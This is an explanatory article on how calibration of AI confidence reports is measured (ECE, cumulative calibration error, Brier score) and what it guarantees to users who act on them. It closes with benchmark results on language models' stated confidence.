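# Calibrated confidence in AI systems and the limits set by online calibration bounds

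## What does it mean for a stated probability to be calibrated?

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. The idea developed in weather forecasting and is now also used to test artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which attach probabilities to diagnoses, their own answers and future events. People and other programs act on these probabilities, so a system can do harm if the events it gives an 80% probability happen only 60% of the time.

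Online calibration theory is a branch of mathematics that studies how close to calibration a forecaster can stay when making forecasts one after another, without assuming anything about what will happen next. Its results are bounds, which are either error levels that some algorithm is certain to stay under or error levels that no algorithm can avoid. The calibration error in these theorems differs slightly from the one that most tests of AI systems report.

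### The weather forecaster

The standard example comes from Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. Each day a forecaster states a probability p that it will rain tomorrow, and the outcome y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. The forecaster is calibrated at 0.3 if it rained on 30% of the days for which p was close to 0.3, and he is calibrated overall if the same holds at every value he uses. On a plot of observed frequency against stated probability, a calibrated record lies on the diagonal. Dawid called this plot an empirical calibration curve, but it is now usually called a reliability diagram. When the probabilities are a system's confidence in its own answers, points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

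Calibration is a property of a record of forecasts, so its definition doesn't require a "true" probability of rain on a given Tuesday. Dawid doubted that such a probability had practical meaning, since it would require a set of days identical to that Tuesday in every relevant respect, and forecasters might not agree on which days those were. But the term "calibrated" hardly applies to a single forecast. If a system gives 0.8 to one answer and the answer is wrong, that tells us very little about the system's calibration.

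### Measuring the error

Write p<sub>t</sub> for the forecast on occasion t, y<sub>t</sub> for the outcome, and T for the number of forecasts, which theorists call the horizon. The theorems mostly concern the cumulative calibration error, which Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, defines as

$$K(T)=\sum_{p}\Bigl|\sum_{t\le T:\,p_t=p}(p-y_t)\Bigr|$$

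For each distinct value p the forecaster used, the inner sum is the expected number of successes minus the actual number. The formula adds up the absolute values of these differences. Dividing K(T) by T gives the average calibration error.

A record of 64 forecasts, which Kolassa uses as a worked example, makes the arithmetic easy:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Expected successes | Observed successes | Observed frequency | Gap |
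|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 9 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 0.88 | 1 |
| All | 64 | 31 | 30 | 0.47 | 5 |

So K(64) is 5, and the average calibration error is 5/64, or 0.078.

Machine-learning papers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE). In principle this is the same average, taken over all the cases a system might meet. In practice many systems hardly ever output the same number twice, so researchers sort forecasts into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compare averages within each bin:

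$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{T}\,\bigl|\bar y_b-\bar p_b\bigr|$$

Here n<sub>b</sub> is the number of forecasts in bin b, and the barred letters are the frequency of success and the mean stated probability in that bin. With one bin for each stated value, the ECE of the 64 forecasts is again 0.078. With two bins, the lower for stated values of 0 and 0.25 and the upper for the rest, the lower bin has 4 expected successes and 5 observed, the upper has 27 expected and 25 observed, and the ECE falls to 3/64, or 0.047. With a single bin, it falls to 0.016. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports the signed version of this single-bin measure, mean confidence minus success rate, as overconfidence.

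K(T), by contrast, pools forecasts only when they are exactly equal, so it can change abruptly when the forecasts shift by tiny amounts.

### Noise in an audit, and the choice of bins

Even a perfectly calibrated system will rarely be right at exactly its stated rate in a finite sample. Suppose it gives 100 answers at 0.8, and each has an independent 80% chance of being right. The number of right answers then follows a binomial distribution, as *Calibration and Sharpness* points out for rainy days, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. The observed frequency therefore has a standard error of 0.04, and about 95% of such samples will contain between 72 and 88 right answers. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 requires 1,600 answers at that one stated value. The standard error is larger if the answers tend to be wrong together, for instance because many questions depend on the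 same fact.

Because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, this noise does not cancel across bins, and the calibrated system above still has an average gap of about 0.03. Most of the gaps in the 64-forecast table are well within noise. For example, 3 successes in 16 is about half a standard error from 0.25. Noise cannot explain gaps in the rows for 0 and 1, because a calibrated forecaster is never wrong there. A single success among events with a stated probability of 0 shows that the forecaster is not calibrated.

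This is why the number of bins matters. Many narrow bins leave few forecasts in each, so noise raises the ECE, while a few wide bins let real errors cancel. Suppose half the answers in the 0.8 to 0.9 bin had a stated probability of 0.82 and were right 72% of the time, while the other half had 0.88 and were right 98% of the time. Each half is off by 0.10, but the average stated probability and the average accuracy are both 0.85, so the binned ECE is zero. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) gives the general rule that, if the frequencies were known exactly, binning could lower the ECE but never raise it.

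A better estimator cannot fully solve this problem. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates an impossibility result for the squared version of ECE. If a model's outputs can fall anywhere in some interval around a value c, then every estimator is off by at least c(1 − c)/2 on average for some distribution of cases. More data does not lower this bound, which is 0.125 at c = 0.5. Roughly, this is because almost no output value ever repeats, so a sample cannot rule out errors that change direction between neighbouring values. Chatterjee and Barber propose a substitute that sorts the forecasts and multiplies the errors of neighbours. On average it never exceeds the squared ECE, and it comes close when the error varies smoothly, which they think is the usual case.

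The impossibility result matters less for confidence scores that a language model writes out, because those scores repeat heavily. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that each used only 15 to 28 distinct values. The choice of bins still affected the ECE. For one set of GPT-5.2 answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the ECE was 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. (The paper's text gives the increase from 10 to 20 bins as about 13%, but the figures in its table give 24%.) The ECE probably rose because ten bins group 90 and 95 together while twenty can separate them, so errors that cancelled within a shared bin now count. With bins that each held the same number of answers, the ECE was 0.051.

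The number of bins does not always matter much. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), on systems that label images pixel by pixel, found that going from 20 to 50 bins barely changed the ECE for most methods and did not change their ranking. The ranking of confidence scales in Dai and Wang's tests also stayed the same across bin counts. Comparing ECEs computed with the same bins therefore seems fairly safe, but an ECE of 0.08 is hard to interpret without knowing the bins and the sample size.

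### The Brier score and honest reporting

An older measure avoids bins altogether. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters were tailoring their forecasts to the scoring system instead of the weather. His remedy, in its modern form, is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$B=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-y_t)^2$$

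Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier counted rain and no-rain separately, so his own figures are twice as large.)

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q but states p. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when p = q, so honesty is the best policy. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. Plain absolute error lacks it. With a belief of 0.7, an honest forecast has an expected absolute error of 0.42, and a false claim of certainty brings that down to 0.30. Under the Brier score the same lie raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30.

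Calibration error is not a proper scoring rule either, and the reason shows up once the Brier score is taken apart. Murphy did this in 1973. If the forecasts take a limited set of values p<sub>k</sub>, each used n<sub>k</sub> times with observed frequency ȳ<sub>k</sub>, and the overall frequency (the base rate) is ȳ, then

$$B=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{T}(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{T}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

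Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains each of the three terms. Calibration is how much the forecaster's score would improve if they replaced every stated value with the frequency observed at that value. Resolution is how far those corrected forecasts would beat a constant forecast of the base rate. Uncertainty is the score of that constant forecast, and it depends only on the outcomes. The decomposition is exact when forecasts are grouped by distinct value, but binning them leaves a remainder. For the 64 forecasts, Kolassa gets a Brier score of 0.199, which is 0.012 for calibration, minus 0.061 for resolution, plus 0.249 for uncertainty, with some rounding.

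Suppose a forecaster states the base rate, 30/64, on all 64 occasions. The expected number of successes equals the observed number, so K(64) and the calibration term are both 0. Resolution is also 0, and the Brier score is 0.249. This forecaster has a lower calibration error than the one in the table, but the forecasts don't help distinguish one case from another. Dawid made the same point about a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain. He wrote that calibration is not sufficient for forecasts to be good, though many take it as a minimum.

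Resolution is also harder to achieve than calibration. Zhu and Ebert observe that a statistical correction can, in principle, always repair calibration after the fact, but cannot improve resolution.

The split also shows why a Brier score should not be treated as a measure of calibration. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed Brier scores for 15 language models on 200 multiple-choice questions and interpreted lower scores as better calibration. But a system that guesses at random among four options and always states 0.25 is perfectly calibrated, and its expected score is 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time and scored 0.103. Had it stated 0.827 for every answer, it would have scored 0.143 with no calibration error. Part of any model's lead on such a table comes from answering more questions correctly.

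### Accuracy and ranking

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in calibration. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death and to give the probability that the guess would fall within a set number of years. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 53.8% and a mean confidence of 53.4%, for an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.025. Claude Haiku 3 had nearly the same accuracy, 53.0%, but its mean confidence was 79.8% and its ECE was 0.267.

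Ranking is also separate from calibration. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The 64-forecast table has 30 successes and 34 failures, and its AUROC is 0.77. The base-rate forecaster gets 0.5, the value for pure chance. Halving every probability in the table leaves the AUROC at 0.77, because the order doesn't change, but raises K(64) from 5 to 14.5. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence that forecasts stated at 0.8 succeed 80% of the time.

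### What a confidence report refers to

A confidence report is any probability that an AI system attaches to its own answer or to an event. Calibration compares reported probabilities with how often the events occur, so it must be clear which event each report refers to. This is clear for a classifier, a program that assigns cases to fixed categories. An output of 0.7 for "disease" is the stated probability that the patient has the disease.

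With language models, it is harder to tell which event a probability refers to. They produce text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a probability for each possible next token. This is the probability that the model outputs that token next, not the probability that its answer is true. On a multiple-choice question, the two can be close enough to use the probability of the answer's letter as the model's confidence. For longer answers, the token probabilities have to be combined. One rule in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) is to take their geometric mean, which turns 0.9 and 0.4 into 0.6, but the result is not the probability of any event. Michael and colleagues found that when a model writes out its reasoning and ends with "the answer should be C", the probability it then gives the letter C mostly reflects that sentence. A variant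 called P(True) uses the probability the model gives the token "true" when asked whether its answer is true.

Verbalized confidence is a number the model writes as part of its answer, and the prompt determines which event the number refers to. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, the number is the probability of being correct, and 25 stands for a blind guess among four options. Dai and Wang instead asked for "confidence", with 0 meaning none. A model that is guessing blindly could reasonably answer 0 to that prompt, although its chance of being right is 25%, and an audit would count the difference as miscalibration.

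Some systems instead draw several answers to the same question and report the share that agree with the most common one. This share estimates the probability that another sample would give the same answer, and a model can reliably repeat a mistake. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, drew three extra answers to each of 100 trivia questions. All three agreed with the original answer in four of one model's nine errors and in two of another's eight. The sample is small, but it shows that agreement and correctness are different events.

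Phrases such as "likely" or "I'm fairly sure" refer to the answer being right but give no number, so an auditor must first decide what probability each phrase stands for. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites an earlier study in which models' hedging did not track how much their repeated answers agreed, whatever the prompt.

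## Why does calibration matter to those who act on an AI system's confidence?

People and programs mostly use a confidence report to decide whether to rely on an answer or do something else. Take a company that lets an AI system answer customers' questions and pays a person to check the doubtful answers. Suppose a check costs 1 and always catches a mistake, while sending out a wrong answer costs 10. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected cost is 10(1 − p) without a check and 1 with one, so skipping the check is cheaper only when p is above 0.9. In general, the threshold is 1 − r/c, where r is the cost of a check and c is the cost of an error.

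The company does not know p, so it has to use the stated probability instead. Suppose the system assigns a probability of 0.95 to each of 1,000 answers, but only 80% of them are right. The company skips every check, sends out 200 wrong answers and loses 2,000, whereas reviewing every answer would have cost 1,000. If 95% of the answers had been right, skipping the checks would have cost 500 and been the correct choice.

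Underconfidence is expensive too. If the system assigns 0.85 confidence to 1,000 answers and 97% are right, the company pays 1,000 to review them all, when the 30 errors would have cost 300 without review.

Some calibration errors are harmless. If 92% of the answers stated at 0.95 had been right, skipping would have cost 800, which is still less than 1,000. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give a more extreme case. A forecaster says 0.4 on half of all days and 0.6 on the rest, but it rains on 20% of the 0.4 days and 80% of the 0.6 days. The ECE is 0.2, yet a person who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 0.5 would make the same choices with corrected forecasts. A person with a threshold of 0.7, however, would leave the umbrella at home on days with an 80% chance of rain.

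### A bound on the loss

Swap regret is how much better a decision maker would have done if, every time it took a given action, it had taken a fixed alternative to that action instead. The company above always skipped the check, and reviewing every time would have saved 1,000, so its swap regret is 1,000.

A general bound applies to any user who best-responds to the forecasts, which means taking the action that would be best if the stated p were accurate. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the user's total swap regret is at most 2K(T), twice the cumulative calibration error. Hu and Wu credit this bound to *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023), where the constant is 4 because payoffs range from −1 to 1.

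The proof is short. Let U(a, y) be the payoff of action a when the outcome is y. If the event has probability q, the expected payoff is

$$U(a;q)=q\,U(a,1)+(1-q)\,U(a,0)$$

This is a straight line in q with a slope between −1 and 1, so the expected payoff changes by at most as much as q does.

Now take the n<sub>p</sub> occasions on which the forecaster stated p, and let ȳ<sub>p</sub> be the frequency with which the event happened on them. The user took the action a\* that is best at probability p, and averaged U(a\*; ȳ<sub>p</sub>). Any other action b would have averaged U(b; ȳ<sub>p</sub>). The difference splits into three parts:

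$$U(b;\bar y_p)-U(a^*;\bar y_p)=\underbrace{U(b;\bar y_p)-U(b;p)}_{\le\,|p-\bar y_p|}+\underbrace{U(b;p)-U(a^*;p)}_{\le\,0}+\underbrace{U(a^*;p)-U(a^*;\bar y_p)}_{\le\,|p-\bar y_p|}$$

The middle part cannot be positive, because a\* is the best action at p. Switching to b therefore gains at most 2|p − ȳ<sub>p</sub>| per occasion, or 2n<sub>p</sub>|p − ȳ<sub>p</sub>| over all of them. Since n<sub>p</sub>|p − ȳ<sub>p</sub>| is p's contribution to K(T), the total gain over all stated values is at most 2K(T). This bound holds even if each stated value gets a different replacement. Swap regret allows only one replacement per action, so it is also at most 2K(T). The argument holds however the outcomes came about.

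The bound applies to the company once its costs are rescaled so that a wrong answer is worth 0, a review 0.9 and a correct unchecked answer 1. K is 1,000 × 0.15 = 150, so the bound is 300, or 3,000 in the original units. The actual regret is 1,000, and its three parts explain why it is below the bound. The first is zero, because a review is worth the same whether or not the answer was right. The second is −500, because reviewing would have been worse by 500 if the confidence of 0.95 had been accurate. The third is 1,500.

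After rescaling, the loss per decision is at most twice the ECE (with one bin for each stated value) times the range of payoffs, so the bound weakens as the stakes rise. With an ECE of 0.05 and a range of 10, the bound is 1 per answer, which is as much as it costs to review every answer. If a wrong answer cost 1,000, the ECE would have to be 0.0005 to keep the bound at 1.

The ECE also gives a lower bound on the largest loss a user can face. Hu and Wu show that a user whose payoff is 1 minus the squared error of the forecast loses exactly the calibration term of the Brier score, which is at least the square of the ECE. So if the ECE is 0.1, some user with payoffs between 0 and 1 loses at least 0.01 per decision, and no such user loses more than 0.2. Because the actual loss is often well below the upper bound, theorists have also studied weaker error measures that still limit users' losses.

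K(T) can be large even for a perfectly calibrated system if its outputs never repeat. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider calibrated forecasts spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. With hindsight, one could replace each forecast with its own outcome, so the measured regret under squared error is at least 1/9 per forecast, however long the record. They propose that the user round the stated probability before acting on it. The bound then holds with the calibration error of the rounded forecasts, which one can estimate from a sample.

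### Users with different stakes

K(T) does not depend on payoffs, so one bound applies to every user. A hospital with a threshold of 0.99, the company with 0.9 and a student with 0.5 can all use the same numbers, and the developer doesn't need to know what any of them has at stake.

A good Brier score does not give this protection. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a series of events, half of which happen, and a forecaster who states only 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time, whether or not the event happens. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.2, better than the 0.25 from stating 0.5 every time. A user then chooses one of two bets on each event. A bet that it will happen wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet that it won't wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. Over 1,000 events, a user who believes the constant 0.5 always bets that the event will happen and gains 400, while a user who follows the better-scoring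 forecasts gains only 300. If the forecaster had stated 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0 and 1, the second user would also have bet every time that the event would happen, and gained 400.

Good ranking isn't enough either. Suppose the company's system states 0.99 for 500 answers, of which 96% are right, and 0.95 for another 500, of which 64% are right. The AUROC is 0.75, well above chance. But both stated values exceed 0.9, so the company skips every check and again loses 2,000. With calibrated values of 0.96 and 0.64, it would skip the first group and review the second, losing 200 to errors in the first and spending 500 on reviewing the second, for a total of 700.

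A company with a record of past outcomes could find by trial that its cutoff should lie between 0.95 and 0.99, and would then need only the ranking. But a company with different costs might need a different cutoff, and would have to find it from its own record.

The saving still comes from how the system ranks its answers. If it had stated 0.8 for every answer, it would have been calibrated and the company would have had no regret, but the company would have paid 1,000 to review everything. Regret compares the user's choices only with other choices based on the same forecasts.

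### Routing, abstention, review and agents

ffrench-Constant and colleagues list passing hard questions to a stronger model, declining to answer and asking for human review among the uses of stated confidence. Each has its own threshold.

In **routing**, a cheap model answers first, and the question goes to a stronger model if the cheap model's confidence is too low. Suppose the stronger model costs s more and is right with probability q, and a wrong answer costs c. The cheap model's answer is then worth keeping when its probability of being right, p, is greater than q − s/c. With s = 1, c = 10 and q = 0.95, the threshold is 0.85. But q should be the stronger model's accuracy on the questions routed to it, which are likely to be harder than average. If q is 0.85 on those questions, the threshold falls to 0.75.

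For **abstention**, suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −k and no answer scores 0. Answering then has a positive expected score when the probability p of being right is greater than k/(1 + k), which is 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.9 for k = 9. If confidence is calibrated, this cutoff can be applied to it directly, but the number of correct answers lost depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the AUROC of language models' confidence, a measure of this separation, at about 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its example, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the correct answers.

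**Human reviewers** miss some errors, so review is worthwhile over a narrower range of confidence than in the opening example. If a reviewer catches a fraction d of errors, review is worthwhile when p is below 1 − 1/(10d). At d = 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.8. It could be lower still if reviewers tend to go along with the system. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes an experiment in which 359 participants followed an AI's advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong, so they rejected only about a fifth of the wrong advice. If a reviewer caught a fifth of errors, review would be worthwhile only when confidence was below 0.5. Trained reviewers may well do better than these participants.

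An **agent**, a system that carries out a task in many steps, has to decide at each step whether to proceed or stop and ask. Errors accumulate across steps. If an agent states 95% confidence at each of ten steps and the steps succeed independently, the whole task should succeed about 60% of the time. If each step actually succeeds 80% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 11% of the time.

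The stakes also vary from step to step, which the 2K(T) bound does not cover because it assumes the same payoffs for all T decisions. Suppose an agent states 0.95 confidence on each of 1,000 steps, and gets 98% of the 900 harmless steps right but only 68% of the 100 irreversible ones. Its record is perfectly calibrated, since 950 steps are right overall, but 32 of the irreversible steps go wrong where a user would expect 5. Protecting users against this requires calibration within each kind of step.

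### How people respond to machine confidence

A program can apply a threshold exactly as the theorem assumes, but people often have to judge a system's confidence from its prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this. They gave 301 participants in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer to every question. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right without seeing the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered short trivia questions.

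With the models' ordinary explanations, participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones:

| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Participants' calibration error was also much higher than the models', on the multiple-choice questions mainly because they trusted the answers too much. The choice of questions may have contributed, because Steyvers and colleagues spread them across the range of model confidence. As a result, the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, which is probably less often than users were accustomed to.

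In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure", "sure") and length of the model's explanations. Participants were more confident when the wording was more confident. They were also more confident when explanations were longer, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, participants' calibration and discrimination both improved.

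Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Learning that an answer is doubtful helps only people who have a better alternative, and most participants did not know the subject and could not abstain or ask an expert.

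*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the system's answers opened with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less and were right more often. The phrases reduced overreliance on the system's wrong answers but did not eliminate it.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined 44% of the time, and those who could consult it declined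 3% of the time. Across the groups with no money at stake, the share of correct answers was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average on a 100-point scale was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

Financial incentives helped a little. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more than 50% sure. When researchers repeated this rule before every question, people with AI access declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, but people without AI declined 41% of the time. In the experiment that combined payment with confidence ratings, people with AI access reported an average confidence of 73.5 and were right 17% of the time. Answering made sense at that level of confidence, which suggests that the main problem was overconfidence rather than how people acted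 on their confidence.

Because the AI was wrong by design, the fall in accuracy doesn't show what would happen in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues also note that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much.

### Do people use the numbers?

Calibrating stated probabilities may do little good if people misread or ignore them. The film experiments and the effect of explanation length partly support this worry. So does research by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, who, according to HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, found that people take a fast response as a sign of confidence even when it isn't. But these findings mostly concern what people infer when no probability is available. When Steyvers and colleagues had the text express different degrees of doubt, people adjusted in the right direction for all three models. This evidence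 seems more relevant to me, although it concerns words, and people might treat "80%" differently from "somewhat sure".

The added loss from misreading stated probabilities is also limited if the misreading is consistent. If a user treats each stated probability as another number at most δ away, using that number in place of p in the same proof raises the bound by at most 2δ per decision. For example, someone who always reads 0.95 as 0.85 could lose up to another 0.2 of the payoff range on each such decision. No similar limit holds for a user who ignores the number and relies on how fluent the answer sounds.

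People who can do the task themselves also need to know how likely they are to be right without the AI. *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment in which, among people of equal ability, those with accurate beliefs about their own ability benefited more from AI assistance.

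## How well calibrated is the confidence that current language models report?

The confidence language models state is usually too high, but the size of the error depends heavily on the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.025 on one set of questions and 0.198 on another. On easy questions, most models are underconfident.

Overconfidence in neural networks predates chatbots. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of it from Guo and colleagues in 2017. The paper also cites a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that language models have information about what they know. Tests from 2026 support both findings.

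### Eleven models on six question sets

Michael and colleagues gave 11 models six sets of questions in English, following a plan they had registered in advance. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the other six were ordinary chat models. On most sets the prompt asked for brief reasoning, an answer and a probability. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. (The paper's tables for the separate sets, weighted by number of questions, give 81% and 72%. The levels are lower, but the gap is still nine points.)

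Averaging those tables over the 11 models shows how much the gap varies:

| Question set | Task | Mean confidence (%) | Correct (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia | 91.0 | 96.2 | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 82.0 | 94.4 | −12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92.4 | 82.0 | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 84.0 | 58.6 | +25 |
| LifeEval | Guessing an age at death | 60.6 | 53.4 | +7 |
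| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer | 68.9 | 52.1 | +17 |

No single correction would work for all six. Subtracting nine points from every stated confidence would help on BoolQ, but on SAT-EN it would widen the gap from 12 points to 21.

On the logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 95% to 97%, while the other seven models solved 29% to 45%. Those seven still stated average confidences of between 64% and 90%. GPT-4o was more confident than GPT-o3 (86% against 82%) but much less accurate (36% against 97%). Michael and colleagues kept only the 86 of the original 230 puzzles that every model had answered in a usable form. This leaves sampling noise of about five points, which is too little to explain GPT-4o's 50-point gap between confidence and accuracy.

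On HaluEval, the models rated answers they had not written. The prompt presented each one as the model's own earlier answer and asked how likely it was to be right. About half of the answers were false. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the answers an average 96% probability of being right, for an ECE of 0.45, the worst of the 11 models. GPT-o3 averaged 54%, with an ECE of 0.02. Telling the models that the answers were theirs may have raised their ratings and caused some of the error. Michael and colleagues did not run a version without that instruction.

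They also discarded 54 responses in which a model said "maybe" or "I'm not sure" instead of answering. These were probably cases of low confidence, so leaving them out makes the models look more confident than they were, but the effect must be tiny because the analysis included about 69,000 responses.

For GPT-4o and two Llama models, the researchers could compare the confidence the models stated in writing with the probabilities the models computed for the answer tokens. The token probabilities tended to be higher, and their ECE was usually slightly worse. The comparison puts the token probabilities at some disadvantage, because the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, which distorts those probabilities.

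### When only the difficulty changes

People are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The table above roughly fits this pattern, but the six sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty.

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary only the difficulty of the question. Each prompt gives a person's sex and current age, and the model has to guess their age at death to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official US life tables give the actual probability that any guess is correct, so the score doesn't depend on which people are sampled.

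When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, and their actual chance of being right was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and their actual chance was 92.0%. The chance of being right rose by 82 percentage points, while confidence rose by 46. If confidence responds this weakly to difficulty, a forecaster whose average confidence matches its average accuracy will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues attribute the effect in both people and models to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy, which would explain it without assuming that models have a motive for overstating their abilities.

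They also defined a question's difficulty as 1 minus the best achievable probability of success, and measured how quickly each model's overconfidence grew with it. A slope of 0 means that overconfidence stays the same as questions get harder, and a slope near 1 means that confidence hardly changes with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so it stated roughly 80% confidence whether it had to be right to within one year or twenty. The chat models had an average slope of 0.732 and an average ECE of 0.150, compared with 0.168 and 0.037 for the reasoning models.

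Some of the models seem to have memorised the life tables, so this result may be weaker evidence that reasoning improves calibration than it looks. A model that has memorised the tables can look up its chance of being right. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each response relied on specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of this in 71% of responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72% from DeepSeek-R1 and 50% from GPT-o3, but in none from GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 3.

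Among responses with no sign of memorisation, overconfidence and the hard-easy effect both remained. But those three reasoning models had only 35 to 45 such responses each, too few to conclude much from. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had 692, with an ECE of 0.037, and is the best evidence that reasoning improves calibration. Claude Sonnet 4's ECE was 0.071, not much better than GPT-4o's 0.084. Both Claude models were also poorly calibrated on the logic puzzles, with ECEs of 0.39 and 0.33. The advantage may be real, but it doesn't seem to hold on every task, and the reasoning models differ from the chat models in other ways too.

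### Private multiple-choice questions

ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, has 200 questions that have never been public, so models are much less likely to have memorised the answers. Fifty need spatial reasoning and fifty need precise arithmetic. Another fifty ask for a particular word from a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. The last fifty ask about facts that a model could not have learned, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each of the 15 models answered every question three times.

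Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five models scored worse than the 0.1875 expected from calibrated random guessing.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, but they ranked Claude Opus 4.6, at 76.0%, first for calibration. The claim is weak, since the two Brier scores differ only beyond the third decimal place and varied between runs by 0.006 and 0.012. By ECE, which measures calibration alone, the best model was GPT-5 at its standard setting, with 0.067, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.069 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort with 0.076. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 0.086.

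Even these differences may be noise. A perfectly calibrated system that gave 200 answers, spread evenly over the ten bins, would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance alone. (It would be lower if most answers had a stated probability near 0% or 100%.) So the test can't reliably rank the best models, and some of them may be better calibrated than their scores suggest. But the ECEs of Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.198) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.344) are much too high to be noise, so the test does show that these models are poorly calibrated.

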